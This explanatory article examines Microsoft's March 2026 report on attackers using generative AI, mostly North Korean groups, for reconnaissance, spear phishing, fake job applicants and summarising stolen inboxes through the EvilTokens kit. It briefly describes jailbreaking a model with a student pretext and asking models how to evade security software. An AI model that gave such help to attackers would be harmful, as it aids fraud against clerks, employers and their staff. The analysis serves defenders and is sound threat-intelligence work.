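# AI-driven reconnaissance and phishing in Microsoft's March 2026 threat report

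## What Microsoft published in March 2026

Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's team of analysts who track hacking groups, published "AI as tradecraft: How threat actors operationalize AI" on the Microsoft Security Blog on 6 March 2026. Tradecraft means a spy's working methods, and a threat actor is any person or group that carries out cyberattacks, whether for a state or for money. The report describes how attackers use generative AI at each stage of an attack, from the first research on a target to the sorting of stolen files. It closes with advice to defenders, much of it about Microsoft's own products.

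Two of the stages come before any break-in. The attacker studies the target, then deceives someone into giving access. Suppose a criminal group wants to get into a furniture importer's network. Its members read the importer's website and the staff's public profiles, and learn which clerk pays the invoices and which shipping agent the company uses. This research before any contact is called reconnaissance. They then register a look-alike domain, a web address made to resemble the shipping agent's, and invent a credit controller who supposedly works there, with a name, a photograph and a career history. The credit controller is a persona, though a stolen identity would work equally well. Using this persona, the group writes to the clerk about an unpaid invoice for a shipment that really arrived last week, and includes a link.

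That message is the lure. Deceiving people by message is called phishing, and this is spear phishing because the group wrote the message for a particular clerk. Sending ten thousand people the same note about a missed parcel would be ordinary phishing. The clerk clicks the link, sees what looks like the company's login page and types in a password. The share of recipients who click the link is the click-through rate, a common measure of how well a lure works. If the credit controller had instead persuaded the clerk to pay the invoice to a new bank account, the fraud would be business email compromise (BEC), in which the attacker impersonates a trusted business contact or writes from that contact's account. Social engineering is the general term for deceiving people into giving access, information or money.

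Patient attackers with good English could do everything in this story by hand, without AI. A large language model (LLM), a type of generative AI that reads and writes text and code, could summarise the clerk's profile and draft the message in a few seconds, in the clerk's own language.

Microsoft's March report says that most malicious use of AI today consists of getting language models to produce text, code or media. Attackers use them to draft lures, translate, summarise stolen data and debug malware, sometimes by jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to produce what its safety rules forbid. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for these purposes and says that "human operators retain control over objectives, targeting, and deployment decisions". Testing the claim that AI multiplies force would require knowing how many lures a group sent before and after it adopted AI, and how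 many of them worked. Outsiders can judge the claim about human control only from traces of how a group works. Microsoft expects the multiplying effect to be clearest in operations run for money, where saved effort directly allows more attempts, and it uses North Korean groups as its main case.

Microsoft had much less to report in February 2024, when it and OpenAI described five state groups (two Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean) trying out language models for research, translation, simple scripts and drafting phishing messages. Microsoft had shared activity it identified from the groups' known infrastructure so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its models. Attackers seemed to treat AI as "another productivity tool". The two companies had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models they monitored. The groups lost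 their accounts. The March 2026 report reuses as an example the 2024 finding on how the North Korean group studied a known software flaw.

### The groups and their names

Every group that Microsoft names in the March report is North Korean and has a name ending in Sleet. Microsoft assigns a type of weather to each country (Typhoon to China, Blizzard to Russia, Sleet to North Korea) and puts a word in front to distinguish groups with different methods, infrastructure or aims. When analysts cannot yet establish the origin of activity with high confidence, they label it with the word Storm and four digits until they know enough to name it or merge it into an existing group.

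- Jasper Sleet, earlier Storm-0287, is the name for North Korea's remote IT worker programme. As Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* explained in June 2025, thousands of workers take jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state, and some also steal data or extort their employers.
- Coral Sleet, earlier Storm-1877, is a financially motivated group that builds fake company websites and develops malware, including a program called OtterCookie. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026), published five days after the March report, is an account of how attackers get OtterCookie onto software developers' computers through staged recruitment, though Microsoft names no group there.
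- Emerald Sleet gathers intelligence from experts on North Korea. In the 2024 account by Microsoft, its members posed as academic institutions and non-governmental organisations to draw out the experts' views on foreign policy.
- Sapphire Sleet steals cryptocurrency. According to Microsoft, it has been active since at least March 2020, and its members pose as recruiters, arrange a technical interview and then direct the candidate to install malicious software.

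Other security companies use different names for these groups. When Microsoft announced the weather scheme, it promised to show some of those names in its products to reflect what it called "analytic overlaps". The Record's *'Denim Tsunami' and 'Mulberry Typhoon'* described the scheme, which replaced one based on chemical elements, as one more set of names for specialists to remember. Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft formerly called Thallium, is known elsewhere as Kimsuky or Velvet Chollima. The names often don't match exactly. Microsoft's current list, for example, gives the outside name Labyrinth Chollima for four different Sleet groups. The March report and another company's research on "the same" group may therefore not cover exactly the same hackers.

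On 29 October 2026, Microsoft ranked these groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises the scale. Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet are at the top stage, "operationalized", Sapphire Sleet is one stage below, and Emerald Sleet is two below. Microsoft judged the operations to be human-directed, as it had in March.

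### Four kinds of statement

The analysts often mix, within a few lines, what they saw a particular group do, what attackers generally do, what an attacker might do, and what the analysts themselves expect to happen. These claims deserve different amounts of trust.

A named observation ties a behaviour to a group, such as Microsoft's report that Jasper Sleet used an application called Faceswap to put the faces of North Korean workers into stolen identity documents. Some of the evidence came from a public online repository that Microsoft's analysts found in October 2024 and described in 2025. It held workers' photographs, both original and AI-enhanced, along with résumés, email accounts, guides to identity theft and records of payments. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that the workers "appear to" use tools like Faceswap for this, but in 2026 it reports the use as observed. The analysts may well have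 gathered more evidence in between, but they do not present any.

In an unnamed observation, Microsoft reports a behaviour without naming the group behind it. For example, it lists the use of cloned voices to impersonate executives in telephone fraud and BEC as "observed behavior", but gives no group, date, victim or number of cases. Presumably somebody did this and Microsoft saw it or heard of it from a partner, but it could have happened twice or every day. Most of what Microsoft writes about phishing messages also belongs in this category, such as the tailoring of a message to the target's job title, employer and recent activity. Counting the items in that list as observations is generous, because Microsoft states only that attackers use AI in these ways and doesn't describe the uses as "observed".

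Microsoft reports observing workers from a named group, Jasper Sleet, asking AI platforms for lists of names that suit a given culture. In the next sentence, it illustrates what the technique could look like, saying that threat actors "might use" certain types of prompt and giving a request for a hundred Greek names as a sample. Nothing in the text indicates that Microsoft intercepted this sample prompt.

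Microsoft writes that agentic AI "could" let attackers refine their phishing campaigns continuously, but that it has not seen such use on a large scale. Agentic AI is a model set up to plan steps, use tools, check results and continue without a new instruction each time. This is a forecast, though the people who made it track attackers for a living, which is a reason to take it seriously.

The trade press did not always distinguish between what Microsoft attributed to specific groups and what it attributed to threat actors in general. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* says North Korean groups use AI to write lures that mimic internal communications, and to write them in several languages with native fluency. Microsoft lists both practices without attributing either to a country. The article also says North Korean groups use AI after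 breaking into a network, for instance to gain higher privileges or locate sensitive records. Microsoft attributes this use to threat actors in general.

Coverage of the report also made attackers' use of AI sound more mature than Microsoft had. SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026) calls AI "a fully embedded operational layer" in attacks. Greg Schlomer, one of two analysts who worked on the research, was more careful in *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast released five days after the report. He thought the North Koreans were "pretty far beyond an experiment". But when the host asked whether the past two months looked materially different from two years earlier, he said "we're just at the start of it" and that in six months he would probably say yes.

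### What is missing, and where Microsoft stands

Microsoft gives no count of campaigns, lures or victims for any of the AI techniques in the March report. It says it has disrupted "thousands of accounts" connected with fraudulent IT workers, but that figure measures Microsoft's enforcement, whether or not the workers used AI. The analysts note that their examples reflect broader trends and do not cover every technique or group. They do not say how common any one example is.

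The report also gives no success rates. Microsoft says that AI-enabled lures are "increasingly effective" and that better grammar raises click-through rates, but it cites no study and does not compare these lures with ones that people wrote unaided. The report does not include the 54 percent figure that Microsoft has given elsewhere for AI-assisted phishing.

Microsoft also does not explain how it identifies AI-written messages. It lists clues for program code, such as emoji used as status markers and conversational comments that seem to show the model's reasoning. It also mentions a clue for manipulated video, which is that faces break up when an object passes in front of them. For messages, it advises defenders to rely less on language and more on the sender's behaviour, the delivery infrastructure and the context. This is sensible advice if AI writes as well as a fluent person does, but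 it also means that readers cannot check the statement that a given lure came from a model.

One analyst on the podcast, introduced as Vlad H., had tracked Coral Sleet for about three years. The group changed little for most of that time. Then, within roughly six months, it sped up, trying new forms of attack in quick succession and dropping the ones that failed. The analysts attributed this to AI use at every step of the group's work. Traces in Coral Sleet's code support that conclusion for malware. For the rest of the group's work, the analysts lack direct proof and infer AI use from the faster pace, which more staff or money could also explain.

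Few organisations are better placed to watch attackers than Microsoft. By early 2024 it was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states. It runs email and sign-in services that attackers both target and use, and by June 2025 it had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. Microsoft also uses this wide view as a selling point. It devotes a section of its annual *Digital Defense Report* to "our unique vantage point" (Microsoft, 2026), and in another 2026 post it calls its ability to observe, act and share intelligence at scale "the differentiation that matters" (Microsoft, 2026).

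Some of the advice at the end of the March report would suit any organisation, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and training staff to recognise phishing. Much of the rest recommends Microsoft products, including Defender for Office 365, Purview, Agent 365, Security Copilot and a new dashboard for AI risks. Microsoft sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, so it gains when customers believe that such attacks are growing. That is a weak reason to doubt the Faceswap finding, which is specific enough for a rival or a victim to contradict, but a better reason to be wary of phrases like "unprecedented speed and volume", which come without figures.

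Microsoft's view also has gaps. It can see the accounts attackers open on its services and the emails that reach its customers, and it has learned through OpenAI what some groups asked a model. But if an attacker drafts a message with a model running on their own computer, Microsoft sees only the finished email.

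## Researching weaknesses, tools and people

An attacker who asks a language model about a target sends the target nothing, so outsiders have even less evidence to find than they do with a phishing email. The best evidence comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read the questions. In the March report, Microsoft divides AI-assisted reconnaissance into research on published software flaws, research on tools and infrastructure, and the study of job postings by people preparing to apply under false names. Microsoft mentions collecting personal details only in passing, in a list of ways to tailor phishing messages, although an attacker has to collect them before writing the messages.

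### Published software flaws

Software companies and independent researchers publish tens of thousands of security flaws a year, partly so that users know to install the fixes. Each flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). To use a flaw, an attacker needs to know which versions of the program are affected, what it allows an intruder to do, what has to happen on the victim's computer first, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. This information is usually spread across the software maker's notice, several researchers' blog posts and one or two code repositories, mostly in English.

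A language model can combine these answers into a page of Korean text and respond to follow-up questions. Microsoft considers this more efficient than manual research but doesn't say by how much. If researchers have already written about a flaw at length, a model might save a beginner a day of reading, but it might save an experienced hacker very little time.

Understanding the flaw is also a small part of the attack. The attacker still needs working code, a target that has not installed the fix and, for many flaws, someone there who will open a file. If the model gets a version number wrong, the attacker may find out only when the attack fails. Models can do some of this work too. By the autumn of 2026, one group had used an AI framework called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and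 Email* (2026).

The only flaw research that Microsoft ties to a named group in its March report is much more modest. Members of Emerald Sleet asked a model about CVE-2022-30190, a flaw in the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, a part of Windows that collected information about faults for Microsoft's support staff. Other programs could start the tool through a special kind of link, and the tool did not properly check the instructions in the link, so it could run commands hidden among them. An attacker could send a Word document that, once opened, fetched a web page containing such a link. The commands then ran with the privileges of the person who had opened the document. The attack did not need macros, the small programs that attackers used to hide in documents and that many organisations had learned to block.

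The flaw, which researchers nicknamed Follina, became widely known at the end of May 2022, when attackers were already using it. Microsoft released a fix in mid-June. The flaw probably appealed to Emerald Sleet because the group's members spend much of their time emailing policy experts.

The example comes from Microsoft's February 2024 post, which mostly covered activity during 2023, but the March report gives no date for it. Some readers thought it was recent, including Apostol (2026), who wrote in *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management* on 9 March 2026 that Emerald Sleet had done this "last month".

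Follina was already an old flaw when the group researched it in 2023. Microsoft had fixed it five months before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so updated Windows computers were already protected. Researching it could still be useful because many organisations install updates late. ChatGPT's answers may have been poor, though. For most of 2023, the training data of OpenAI's main models ended in September 2021, before Follina was public, so a model without web search would have had little information about it unless the user pasted in an article. Microsoft published neither the questions nor the answers, and it did not connect them to any attack.

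On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in March, host Sherrod DeGrippo asked Greg Schlomer whether North Korean groups were using AI for vulnerability research. "I don't know that we've seen that specifically," Schlomer answered, although the report he had worked on contained the Emerald Sleet example. He may have thought the question was about finding previously unknown flaws, which is what specialists often mean by "vulnerability research." DeGrippo had just mentioned Citrine Sleet, a North Korean group that had chained together two flaws in Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome browser. Or he may not have been thinking of the Emerald Sleet finding, which was two years old. Either way, it seems unlikely that Microsoft's North Korea analysts had a more recent case.

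Schlomer thought this was because of how the groups are organized. The North Korean groups that took up AI earliest were Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet, and Jasper Sleet's IT workers belong to loosely connected cells that choose their own tools. Groups such as Citrine Sleet and Jade Sleet are more bureaucratic, he said, and probably can't simply start experimenting with a new technology. If he is right, a group that had shown it could exploit browser flaws was among the slower ones to try AI. His colleague Vlad H. described how an attacker could set AI agents to watch for newly published flaws and write attack code for each, and DeGrippo replied that researchers in the industry had tried this with good results. Neither named an attacker who was doing it.

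### Tools and infrastructure

Microsoft writes that attackers also ask models to recommend programs and servers. They ask about remote access tools, which let someone operate a computer from elsewhere, and about software that disguises code so that security products don't recognise it. They look for cloud services that could host a command-and-control server, which sends an intruder's instructions to infected computers. They also ask how to evade endpoint detection and response, the security software that watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour.

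A model can return a shortlist with the strengths, costs and setup of each option. Most of this is ordinary knowledge for a system administrator. Help desks use remote access tools to repair colleagues' laptops, software firms disguise their code to make it harder to copy, and businesses rent cloud servers. A model therefore has little reason to refuse a request to compare five such products. In one of Microsoft's examples of jailbreaking, the user claims to be a cybersecurity student and asks how reverse proxies work. A reverse proxy is a server that stands in front of a website and passes visitors' requests on to it. Phishers use them, but so do most large websites, and a model would probably explain them even if the user didn't claim to be a student.

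The attacker saves hours of reading product documentation and forum threads, and perhaps more by not picking the wrong tool. Microsoft gives no figures for this either. The attacker still needs a server and a payment method that investigators can't trace, and has no assurance that the recommended tool will work against a particular victim's security software. Advice on evading that software also goes out of date quickly, because its makers read the same public sources and have probably had a chance to respond by the time a method reaches a model's training data.

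Microsoft names no group in its March passage on tool research, and the closest named examples are in its 2024 post. Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, used models to understand widely available cybersecurity tools, which Microsoft called "limited exploration". The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm sought help with code to evade detection and with disabling antivirus software. Salmon Typhoon, another Chinese group, asked a model for code with potentially malicious uses and was refused. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military hacking group, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly in connection with the war in Ukraine. Microsoft put those questions in the same category as Emerald Sleet's search for policy experts, "LLM-informed reconnaissance", so a count of groups using AI for "reconnaissance" would mix very different activities.

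### People

Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that attackers tailor phishing messages with "scraped target data (such as job title, company, recent activity)". "Recent activity" could be a promotion, a talk or a comment on somebody's post. Scraping means using a program to copy information from web pages in bulk, and it long predates language models. Microsoft doesn't say where the details come from, but the most likely sources are public ones such as LinkedIn profiles, staff pages, press releases, conference programmes and social media posts. Criminals also trade databases from earlier break-ins, which can supply addresses and telephone numbers missing from public pages.

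A model can write the scraping program. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Crimson Sandstorm had asked for code that appeared to be meant partly for scraping. A model can also turn each messy page the program collects into a short record of who the person is, where they work and what they have done recently, ready for use in a message.

A model saves little time on a single target, since reading up on the furniture importer's clerk might take ten minutes by hand. At that pace, researching 5,000 clerks would take one person more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, which is why criminals who wrote to thousands of people have mostly sent them all the same message. With a model, they can quickly learn a little about everyone on the list. The model can't supply facts that nobody has published or leaked, and it may merge two people with the same name or mistake an old job for a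 current one. Such mistakes matter less to a criminal writing to thousands than to someone trying to win over one particular expert, who may recognize the deception from a single wrong detail.

Emerald Sleet works in this second way. Schlomer said its members had followed "pretty much the same playbook" for nearly a decade, sending their targets malicious files or, more recently, just asking them questions. In the 2024 post, Microsoft reported that the group had used models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts on North Korea that focused on defence or the country's nuclear weapons programme.

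Experts' names are easy to find, because think tanks publish their experts' photographs, specialisms and often email addresses for journalists. After so many years, Emerald Sleet presumably had a good list already, so a model could help more with understanding the people on it. To get a nuclear specialist talking, a North Korean officer posing as a colleague has to know what the specialist has argued and which questions would sound natural, and a summary of a dozen policy papers would be a quick start. This is a guess at how the group benefited. Microsoft reports the subject of the research and says the group also had models generate content probably meant for spear phishing, but it does not show that any expert identified by a model was then sent a message. Salmon Typhoon also asked about notable individuals, and Microsoft thought its questions resembled the use of a search engine.

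### Reading a stolen inbox

A mailbox can show who approves a company's payments, which invoices are due and how two colleagues address each other, details that public pages rarely show. In March, Microsoft listed summarising large volumes of stolen emails among the things attackers do with AI after a break-in, but did not name anyone who had done it. A commercial service for summarising stolen emails had opened in February.

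The service, EvilTokens, combined a phishing kit with a chatbot that read victims' email, and its operators sold it over the messaging app Telegram. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), published on 22 September, ranks it among the top services of its type and lists its elements as AI-assisted lures, automated infrastructure and token theft. A token is the digital pass that a login system issues after a successful sign-in so the user does not have to sign in again for every page. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that Microsoft calls the operator Storm-2992.

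The EvilTokens kit exploited a sign-in method meant for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions, printers and conference-room equipment. Normally the device displays a short code, and its owner types the code into a Microsoft page on a phone or laptop to approve the sign-in. With EvilTokens, the attacker started the sign-in, and the victim received the code through a lure, such as a notice about an expiring password. When the victim entered the code on Microsoft's genuine page, the attacker gained access without needing the password. Changing the password did not necessarily end that access. In an earlier account of a campaign it linked to EvilTokens, Microsoft attributed the campaign's higher success rate to automation that got around the 15-minute limit on the codes, an advantage that did not depend on how well an AI model writes.

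*Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) quotes Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, on what the chatbot could do once a customer was inside. Masada said AI helped the criminals "decide who to target, who to impersonate". The chatbot could summarise and translate emails, work out who held which role in an organisation, and identify relationships of trust. Customers could use ready-made prompts to find discussions of wire transfers, vendors' invoices, the organisation's "money movers" and the best people to impersonate. The chatbot could also recommend a fraud strategy and draft the message.

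At the furniture importer, the clerk's inbox would show the amount and due date of the shipping agent's next invoice, the name of the manager who approves large payments, and how that manager writes when in a hurry. The group could then pose as the clerk when writing to the manager, or as the importer when writing to the shipping agent. One successful phishing message lets the attackers research everyone the victim corresponds with, so reconnaissance can continue after a break-in, although it is usually thought of as coming before one.

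Microsoft told Greig that criminals used to need days or weeks to search a stolen inbox for opportunities, and that EvilTokens largely automated the work, completing it within minutes. Microsoft has offered no other time comparison for any of the research described here. The claim is believable because language models are good at summarising and sorting email. Jamie Levy of the security company Huntress similarly said in a May episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026) that an attacker went from a captured token to a drafted fraud email within minutes. Both estimates cover only the preparation, after which the criminals still had to get somebody to pay and needed a bank account to receive the money.

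Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, mostly in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, India and France. That averages little more than one inbox per organisation, so the attackers probably held a single account in most of them. These figures don't show how many of the inboxes attackers ran through the chatbot, how many frauds followed or how much the victims lost.

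Accounts of the kit's price differ. Greig and EconoTimes both give Microsoft's figures of $1,500 to join and a $500 subscription, which Greig describes as monthly. A Coinbase investigator told Roberts that the kit sold for $100 to $300 a month (*Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, 2026). Roberts also reports that the operators took in about $1.1 million in cryptocurrency from more than 700 addresses between October 2025 and June 2026, starting four months before the launch date Microsoft gives. That averages roughly $1,570 per address, which could be one joining fee or several months at the lower price. A small-time criminal could afford either price, and Coinbase's investigators were most alarmed by how little technical skill the kit required.

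A Microsoft spokesperson told Greig that the service used several AI models but declined to name them. Microsoft did credit OpenAI as an important partner in the takedown. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 150 other domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men in September and released them on bail while the investigation continued. According to Coinbase, the operators were by then working on tools to target Gmail accounts and Okta, a company that handles sign-ins for other businesses.

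## Researching jobs and building fake applicants

Microsoft also counts reading job advertisements as reconnaissance. The label fits attackers who get into a company by getting a job there, since an advertisement lists what an applicant needs, down to the names of the programs the team uses. These attackers are mostly the North Korean IT workers whom Microsoft tracks as Jasper Sleet. Their use of AI is the most detailed example in the March report.

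### How the scheme works

A worker in North Korea, China or Russia starts with a false identity that suits the country where the job is. Microsoft explained in June 2025 that workers steal identities, rent them from willing people or buy invented ones with matching documents. The worker then opens an email account, fills in a LinkedIn profile and posts sample code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. After that, the worker applies for remote jobs, often through a staffing company.

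Some steps require a person in the employer's country. A paid helper, or facilitator, gets the false identity through the background check, lends a bank account and receives the employer's laptop. The facilitator keeps the laptop running at home, often alongside others in what investigators call a laptop farm, and installs software that lets the worker operate it from abroad. To the employer, the connection appears to come from the facilitator's location, such as Ohio. The facilitator keeps part of the wages and forwards the rest.

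The US Treasury estimated that such schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In January 2025 US prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three facilitators over work at at least 64 American companies. Ten of those companies had paid a total of at least $866,255, an average of about $87,000 each. Facilitators face the greatest legal risk because American courts can reach them. In April 2026 two Americans received sentences of 108 and 92 months for a scheme that compromised more than 80 people's identities, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported.

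A job also gives the worker a company account, a laptop and a reason to open company files. In one case, Microsoft found four user accounts connecting PiKVM devices to employer-issued computers. A PiKVM is a cheap device that lets someone operate a computer remotely, and security software on the computer may not detect it. Outsiders used the devices to take sensitive data, and Microsoft traced the activity to Jasper Sleet. Other workers have threatened to publish an employer's data unless the employer paid them. Many seem to just do the work, though, and some companies that unknowingly hired them considered them among their most talented staff.

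### From job advertisement to application

Microsoft calls the research behind an application "persona narrative development and role alignment", which means finding out what a believable candidate for a given job looks like. It links this research to Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet and Sapphire Sleet. Coral Sleet and Sapphire Sleet more often pose as the employer, but inventing a vacancy requires the same vocabulary as applying for one. Microsoft describes the steps only for Jasper Sleet.

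Workers in the group have asked AI platforms for lists of culturally fitting names and for email address formats to match an identity. Microsoft's sample prompts, one for Greek names and one for email formats using the name Jane Doe, are only illustrations. A worker with a stolen identity already has a name, so the name lists are presumably for people the group invents, or perhaps for their references.

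Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows why a worker might need such help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found North Korean workers among its users, and the report includes simulated versions of their requests. In one, the user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from. In others, the user asks for an example of an Australian telephone number and whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science. An interviewer in Sydney or Manchester would quickly notice these small gaps in knowledge.

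Jasper Sleet's workers also use AI tools to extract and summarise the required skills from advertisements for software and IT jobs, then adjust the fake identity to fit. Microsoft reports this as something it observed the group doing, but gives no sample prompt. Recruiters often search applications for the terms in their own advertisement, so a résumé that repeats those terms is more likely to reach a human reader. Tailoring an application by hand takes a quarter of an hour, so a model helps more when the worker is applying for fifty jobs, or for jobs in an unfamiliar field. In September 2026 TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical* reported that the security company Huntress had found the applicants had moved beyond technology into healthcare, sales and marketing.

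Viewing a vacancy and applying for it leave traces with the employer, but asking an AI model about it doesn't. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) described activity on Workday, a service that many companies use to advertise jobs and manage staff. Several outside accounts, using internet addresses that Microsoft already linked to Jasper Sleet, requested the same recruitment functions in the same repeating pattern. Microsoft acknowledged that honest applicants use those functions too, but the repetition across accounts was suspicious. The activity shows that the group searched for jobs systematically, but not that it used AI. For evidence of AI use, Microsoft cited its March report, which it said showed that the workers use AI "at scale" to analyse postings. The March report doesn't give the number of postings they analysed.

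In March, Microsoft listed fake portfolios of programming work and AI-assisted résumés and cover letters, tailored to particular job descriptions, among the behaviours it had observed. It did not attribute the résumés and cover letters to a group. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, however, the analysts linked the practice to IT workers, describing some who used language models to write résumés, LinkedIn pages and cover letters.

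A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported something similar. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts that produced material for what looked like fraudulent applications for remote jobs. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, only that they behaved like the North Korean workers described in public reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025), some had tried to use ChatGPT to produce résumés in bulk from job descriptions, skill templates and ready-made American personas. This is the closest any of these companies comes to describing mass production, though the users are only reported to have attempted it.

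### Faces and voices

The workers also used Faceswap, the application that put their faces into stolen identity documents, to make polished portraits for their résumés. Microsoft found cases in which they used one AI-generated photograph for several personas, with slight changes. A figure in the March report shows two résumés for supposedly different people, with portraits that differ only in the background. Microsoft's June 2025 post has a figure with almost the same caption, so the résumés may well come from the online repository that its analysts found in October 2024.

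Reusing a photograph saves work but leaves evidence. An employer who receives only one of the two résumés has no reason to be suspicious, but a staffing company or job site that receives both can compare them. In 2025 Microsoft noted that the workers also often reused names and profiles instead of creating a new persona for each job. This looks careless when image and text tools can produce a new identity in minutes, but perhaps the workers had spent time making a few profiles look established and did not want to start again.

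Microsoft reports that Jasper Sleet has used voice-changing software in interviews to mask accents, "enabling them to pass as Western candidates". In June 2025, it had described the workers as experimenting with such software. The later wording implies that the software works, but Microsoft does not describe an interview in which it did. The software changes only how a worker sounds, so the worker still has to understand the questions and answer them in good English, possibly by reading a model's reply from another screen.

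Microsoft's March 2026 list of observed behaviours also includes video overlays that replace the applicant's face during a live call, though Microsoft again doesn't name a group that uses them. As of June 2025, the company had not itself seen anyone combine an AI voice with AI video. The FBI (2025) had reported that January that North Korean workers were swapping their faces in video interviews. It probably learned this from employers, who see interviews that Microsoft usually does not.

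Microsoft expected that convincing voice and video might let North Korean IT workers do without the accomplices who sat interviews for them. There is little sign of that so far. Eleven countries warned in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) posted on 31 July, that the workers were increasingly likely to use go-betweens in job interviews, and even to have them meet employers in person.

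McKenzie's *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (2026) helps to explain why. The researcher talked their way into the Slack workspaces where one cell coordinated its work. The account follows a recruit called Jasmine, whom the cell chose as a "caller" because she spoke good English. She had no technical skills and had never sat an interview. Within days the cell had given her a persona and booked her to meet a client's chief executive, while other members did the technical work. A caller has a real face and voice, so there is no software to fail mid-conversation. Other cells do rely on software. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that investigators from the company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that used AI in its interviews.

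Voice cloning, which is also on the March list, imitates a particular person and requires recordings of them, whereas a voice changer disguises the speaker. At the furniture importer, a criminal might use a clone of the managing director's voice to ring the clerk and demand an urgent transfer. Microsoft does not link voice cloning to any group, and the IT workers don't need to sound like a particular person. The closest to a named case is in Microsoft's October 2026 ranking of North Korean groups, which IntelFusions summarised as attributing "possible" AI-generated voice and video to Emerald Sleet.

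### Keeping the job

Once hired, the worker has to answer colleagues, respond to code reviews and produce work every week. Microsoft reports that Jasper Sleet uses AI to overcome language barriers, reply faster and meet these daily expectations. Its example prompt, "help me respond to this email", is an ordinary office request. Microsoft says threat actors more generally also ask models technical questions and use AI to keep the same tone across email, chat and documents. A consistent tone would be especially useful to a worker who holds several jobs under different names, or to a team whose members take turns posing as one employee.

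Most of the AI use appears to happen after the person has been hired. About 80 percent of the activity on the accounts Anthropic examined was consistent with someone who already had a job. By subject, 61 percent was front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that people see), 26 percent was general programming, 10 percent interview preparation and 3 percent work on servers and databases. The simulated requests include how to use Outlook, what a smiley made of punctuation marks means, and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about the season's first picnic.

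Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. But Microsoft called them "highly skilled" in 2025, and the eleven countries wrote in 2026 that the workers often have advanced technical abilities. Anthropic sees only what people ask its model, and good programmers now also use AI for much of their routine code, so heavy use alone does not prove that someone can't work without it. The question about Outlook is harder to explain this way. The workforce is most likely a mix of experienced developers, beginners who rely on a model for everything, and people like Jasmine whose job is to talk.

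### Ordinary requests from dishonest applicants

The North Korean IT workers mostly don't have to get around a model's safety rules, as attackers who want malicious code usually do. "There really is no jailbreaking," a Microsoft analyst said on the podcast. The transcript attributes the line to the host, but the speaker was evidently Greg Schlomer. Developers want their models to be good at tailoring a résumé to a job advertisement, and a North Korean worker's request can be word for word the same as a legitimate applicant's, so a model that refused one would have to refuse the other.

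The request is fraudulent because of who sends it, and AI companies can sometimes identify the sender by other means. Anthropic began with accounts that public reporting had exposed, and found more through information that partners shared privately. In a related case from October 2024, its automated systems banned two of four accounts belonging to the people behind Contagious Interview, a campaign of staged recruitment, before anyone had typed a prompt. The owners had used internet addresses and domains that other companies had already tied to North Korea. They then abandoned the other two accounts. Such checks work well against careless users, but a worker with a clean address and a rented identity looks like any other customer.

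Schlomer estimated that the Jasper Sleet operation had "somewhere on the order of thousands of operators", but did not explain how Microsoft had arrived at that figure. The analysts believed the operators used to be limited by how quickly they could build believable personas, each with its own accounts and emails. In their view, AI "completely removes that as a bottleneck", so the only remaining limit is the number of hours in a day for applying.

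That is probably too strong. In September 2026 the cell that McKenzie infiltrated was still giving Jasmine a quota of accounts to build over two to three weeks. Job sites ask for working telephone numbers and identity documents, which no language model can supply. The scheme also needs people to host laptops, receive wages and attend interviews. Making personas easier to create should therefore raise the number of applications a good deal more than the number of jobs. Anthropic thought AI had removed a different bottleneck, the years of training that North Korea used to give its IT workers at elite universities. Neither company has published how many jobs the average worker won before and after taking up AI, which would settle the matter.

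Microsoft has mostly responded by closing accounts and warning customers. The "thousands of accounts" it had disrupted by March 2026 may include the 3,000 email accounts it had suspended by June 2025, as well as other kinds of account, so we can't tell from the two figures whether enforcement grew. If there are thousands of workers, 3,000 accounts could be as few as one per worker, and a new Outlook account is free.

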